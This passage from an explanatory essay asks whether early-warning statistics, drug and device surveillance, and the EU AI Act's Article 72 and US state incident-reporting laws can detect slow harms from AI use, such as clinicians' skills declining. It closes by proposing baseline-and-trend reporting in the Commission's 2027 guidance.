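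The coding company could see something similar in its backlog of faults. If its developers can fix 20 faults a week and 15 new ones arrive, they will need 10 weeks to clear an extra 50 left by a bad week. If 18 arrive, they will need 25 weeks, and if more than 20 arrive, the backlog will grow without limit. Recovery from a bad week would slow down before the backlog got out of control.

The best evidence comes from experiments. In one reported in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a Michigan lake dominated by smaller fish and left a neighboring lake alone. Warning signs appeared in the algae measurements more than a year before the food web finished changing.

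Ordinary monitoring data have been much less useful. In 2016, Sarah Burthe and colleagues examined 126 long records of marine and freshwater species. When they used rising variance as the warning sign, only 9% of the cases with a warning, an abrupt change or both had a warning that matched a change. Another 53% had a warning without a change, and 38% had a change without a warning. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out in 2012 that researchers who study only systems that collapsed will find apparent warnings too often, because even a collapse caused by chance can look as if it had been approaching.

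Nobody appears to have shown that these signals predict slow harm from AI. With 50 weekly readings, the standard error of φ is about 0.12 when its true value is 0.5, so a rise to 0.7 the following year could easily go unnoticed. Many slow harms may also have no tipping point, and some thresholds give no such warning. For example, a word limit made an agent forget a user's favorite cosmetics brand.

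### Why AI is harder to monitor than a drug

Unlike a drug, a coding agent can change during a study. If the provider releases a new model every four months, the company's two-year holdout will cover six models, and a loss in month 18 might come from the current model, an earlier one or the whole sequence. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same difficulty with platform experiments in which the product keeps changing. The company can still measure the effect of having an agent at all, which is often more useful to know. To isolate the effect of one upgrade, it could randomly delay that upgrade for some teams.

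Tight testing budgets could also substantially delay the detection of new risks, according to simulations in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025). The simulations were based on tests of the length of tasks AI can complete.

Comparison groups that don't use AI are also becoming harder to find. A developer who is not given an AI tool during a study can still use a chatbot on a phone, and a student without the school's AI tutor can find another one. If 40% of the comparison group uses a similar tool with the same effect, a true loss of 10 points will look like a loss of 6, and detecting it will take about 2.8 times as many people. Researchers can instead vary how much people use AI or ask users to stop for a while, but neither fully replaces a comparison with people who never started.

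The coding company is unusual because it has both the record of AI use and the results. More often, a chatbot's developer has the conversations, while schools have the exam scores and hospitals have the health records. Users could agree to let these records be linked, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Without linked data, a developer can monitor its model's replies for years and still not know whether anyone's skills or health have changed.

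### Drug, device and AI rules

Drug regulation combines reports of individual cases with studies of whole groups. In the United States, manufacturers generally have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected side effect. The Food and Drug Administration can also require further studies after approval and search large collections of insurance and hospital records for patterns.

The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows why case reports are not enough. Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after its approval, because a trial of about 2,600 people had linked it to heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems. Patients taking the drug had 1.50 such events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller. The excess became clear only through comparison with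 people who had not taken it.

Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires medical device manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain less serious incidents and side effects if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. Manufacturers must specify the expected frequency in advance, which gives them a fixed baseline.

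The EU's AI Act also requires continued monitoring of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, education and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyze data on these systems' performance "throughout their lifetime". An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk unless the employer also used it for something like evaluating staff.

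The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, changed the dates when it took effect in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The postponement does not cover Article 72 itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Article 72's monitoring duties and the duty to report serious incidents as binding since 2 August 2026 for AI in one group of regulated products. These duties have limited practical content so far, because the monitoring is supposed to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the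 Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. It also exempts most high-risk systems on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterward.

American state laws on the most advanced AI models rely mainly on incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as sharing one template, but their deadlines differ:

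| Law | What triggers a report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days |
| California, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

In Illinois, a developer has only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Wilson Sonsini.

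### Would incident rules catch a trend?

Incident rules would probably miss most of the slow harms that researchers worry about. Suppose doctors who use an AI tool gradually lose some of their own skill, and the share of colonoscopies in which they find adenomas without the tool falls from 28% to 26%. Over 100,000 such colonoscopies, doctors would tell 2,000 more patients that they had no adenomas when they did. Some of those patients might later develop cancer, but nobody could tell which of them a more practiced doctor would have helped.

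The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health. "Indirectly" might include these cancers, but the tool would not have malfunctioned, and there would be no particular event to report. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. If the decline is gradual, the developer might never reach that point. The state definitions also focus on severe events, and KPMG's example is unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury.

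Other parts of these laws could help a little. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law, not whether its users have changed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a state report with combined information about incidents. That report could reveal that incidents are becoming more common, if someone recognized and reported each one.

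Article 72 is better suited to finding trends because it requires data over a system's whole lifetime. However, it covers the AI system's performance and compliance with the Act. A polyp detector could stay just as accurate for ten years while the doctors using it became less able to find polyps without it. The Act's requirements on human oversight might give regulators a reason to ask about those doctors' skills, but Article 72 does not explicitly require providers to measure them.

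The Commission could address this in its 2027 guidance by borrowing from the device law. Before release, a provider would name a few outcomes that may change slowly, such as users' performance without the tool, and record their starting levels. It would then report any significant decline, even if no incident had occurred. The guidance would also have to set an acceptable rate of false alarms. A provider that tested one measure every week at the usual 5% significance level would expect two or three false alarms a year, and might soon start to ignore alarms.
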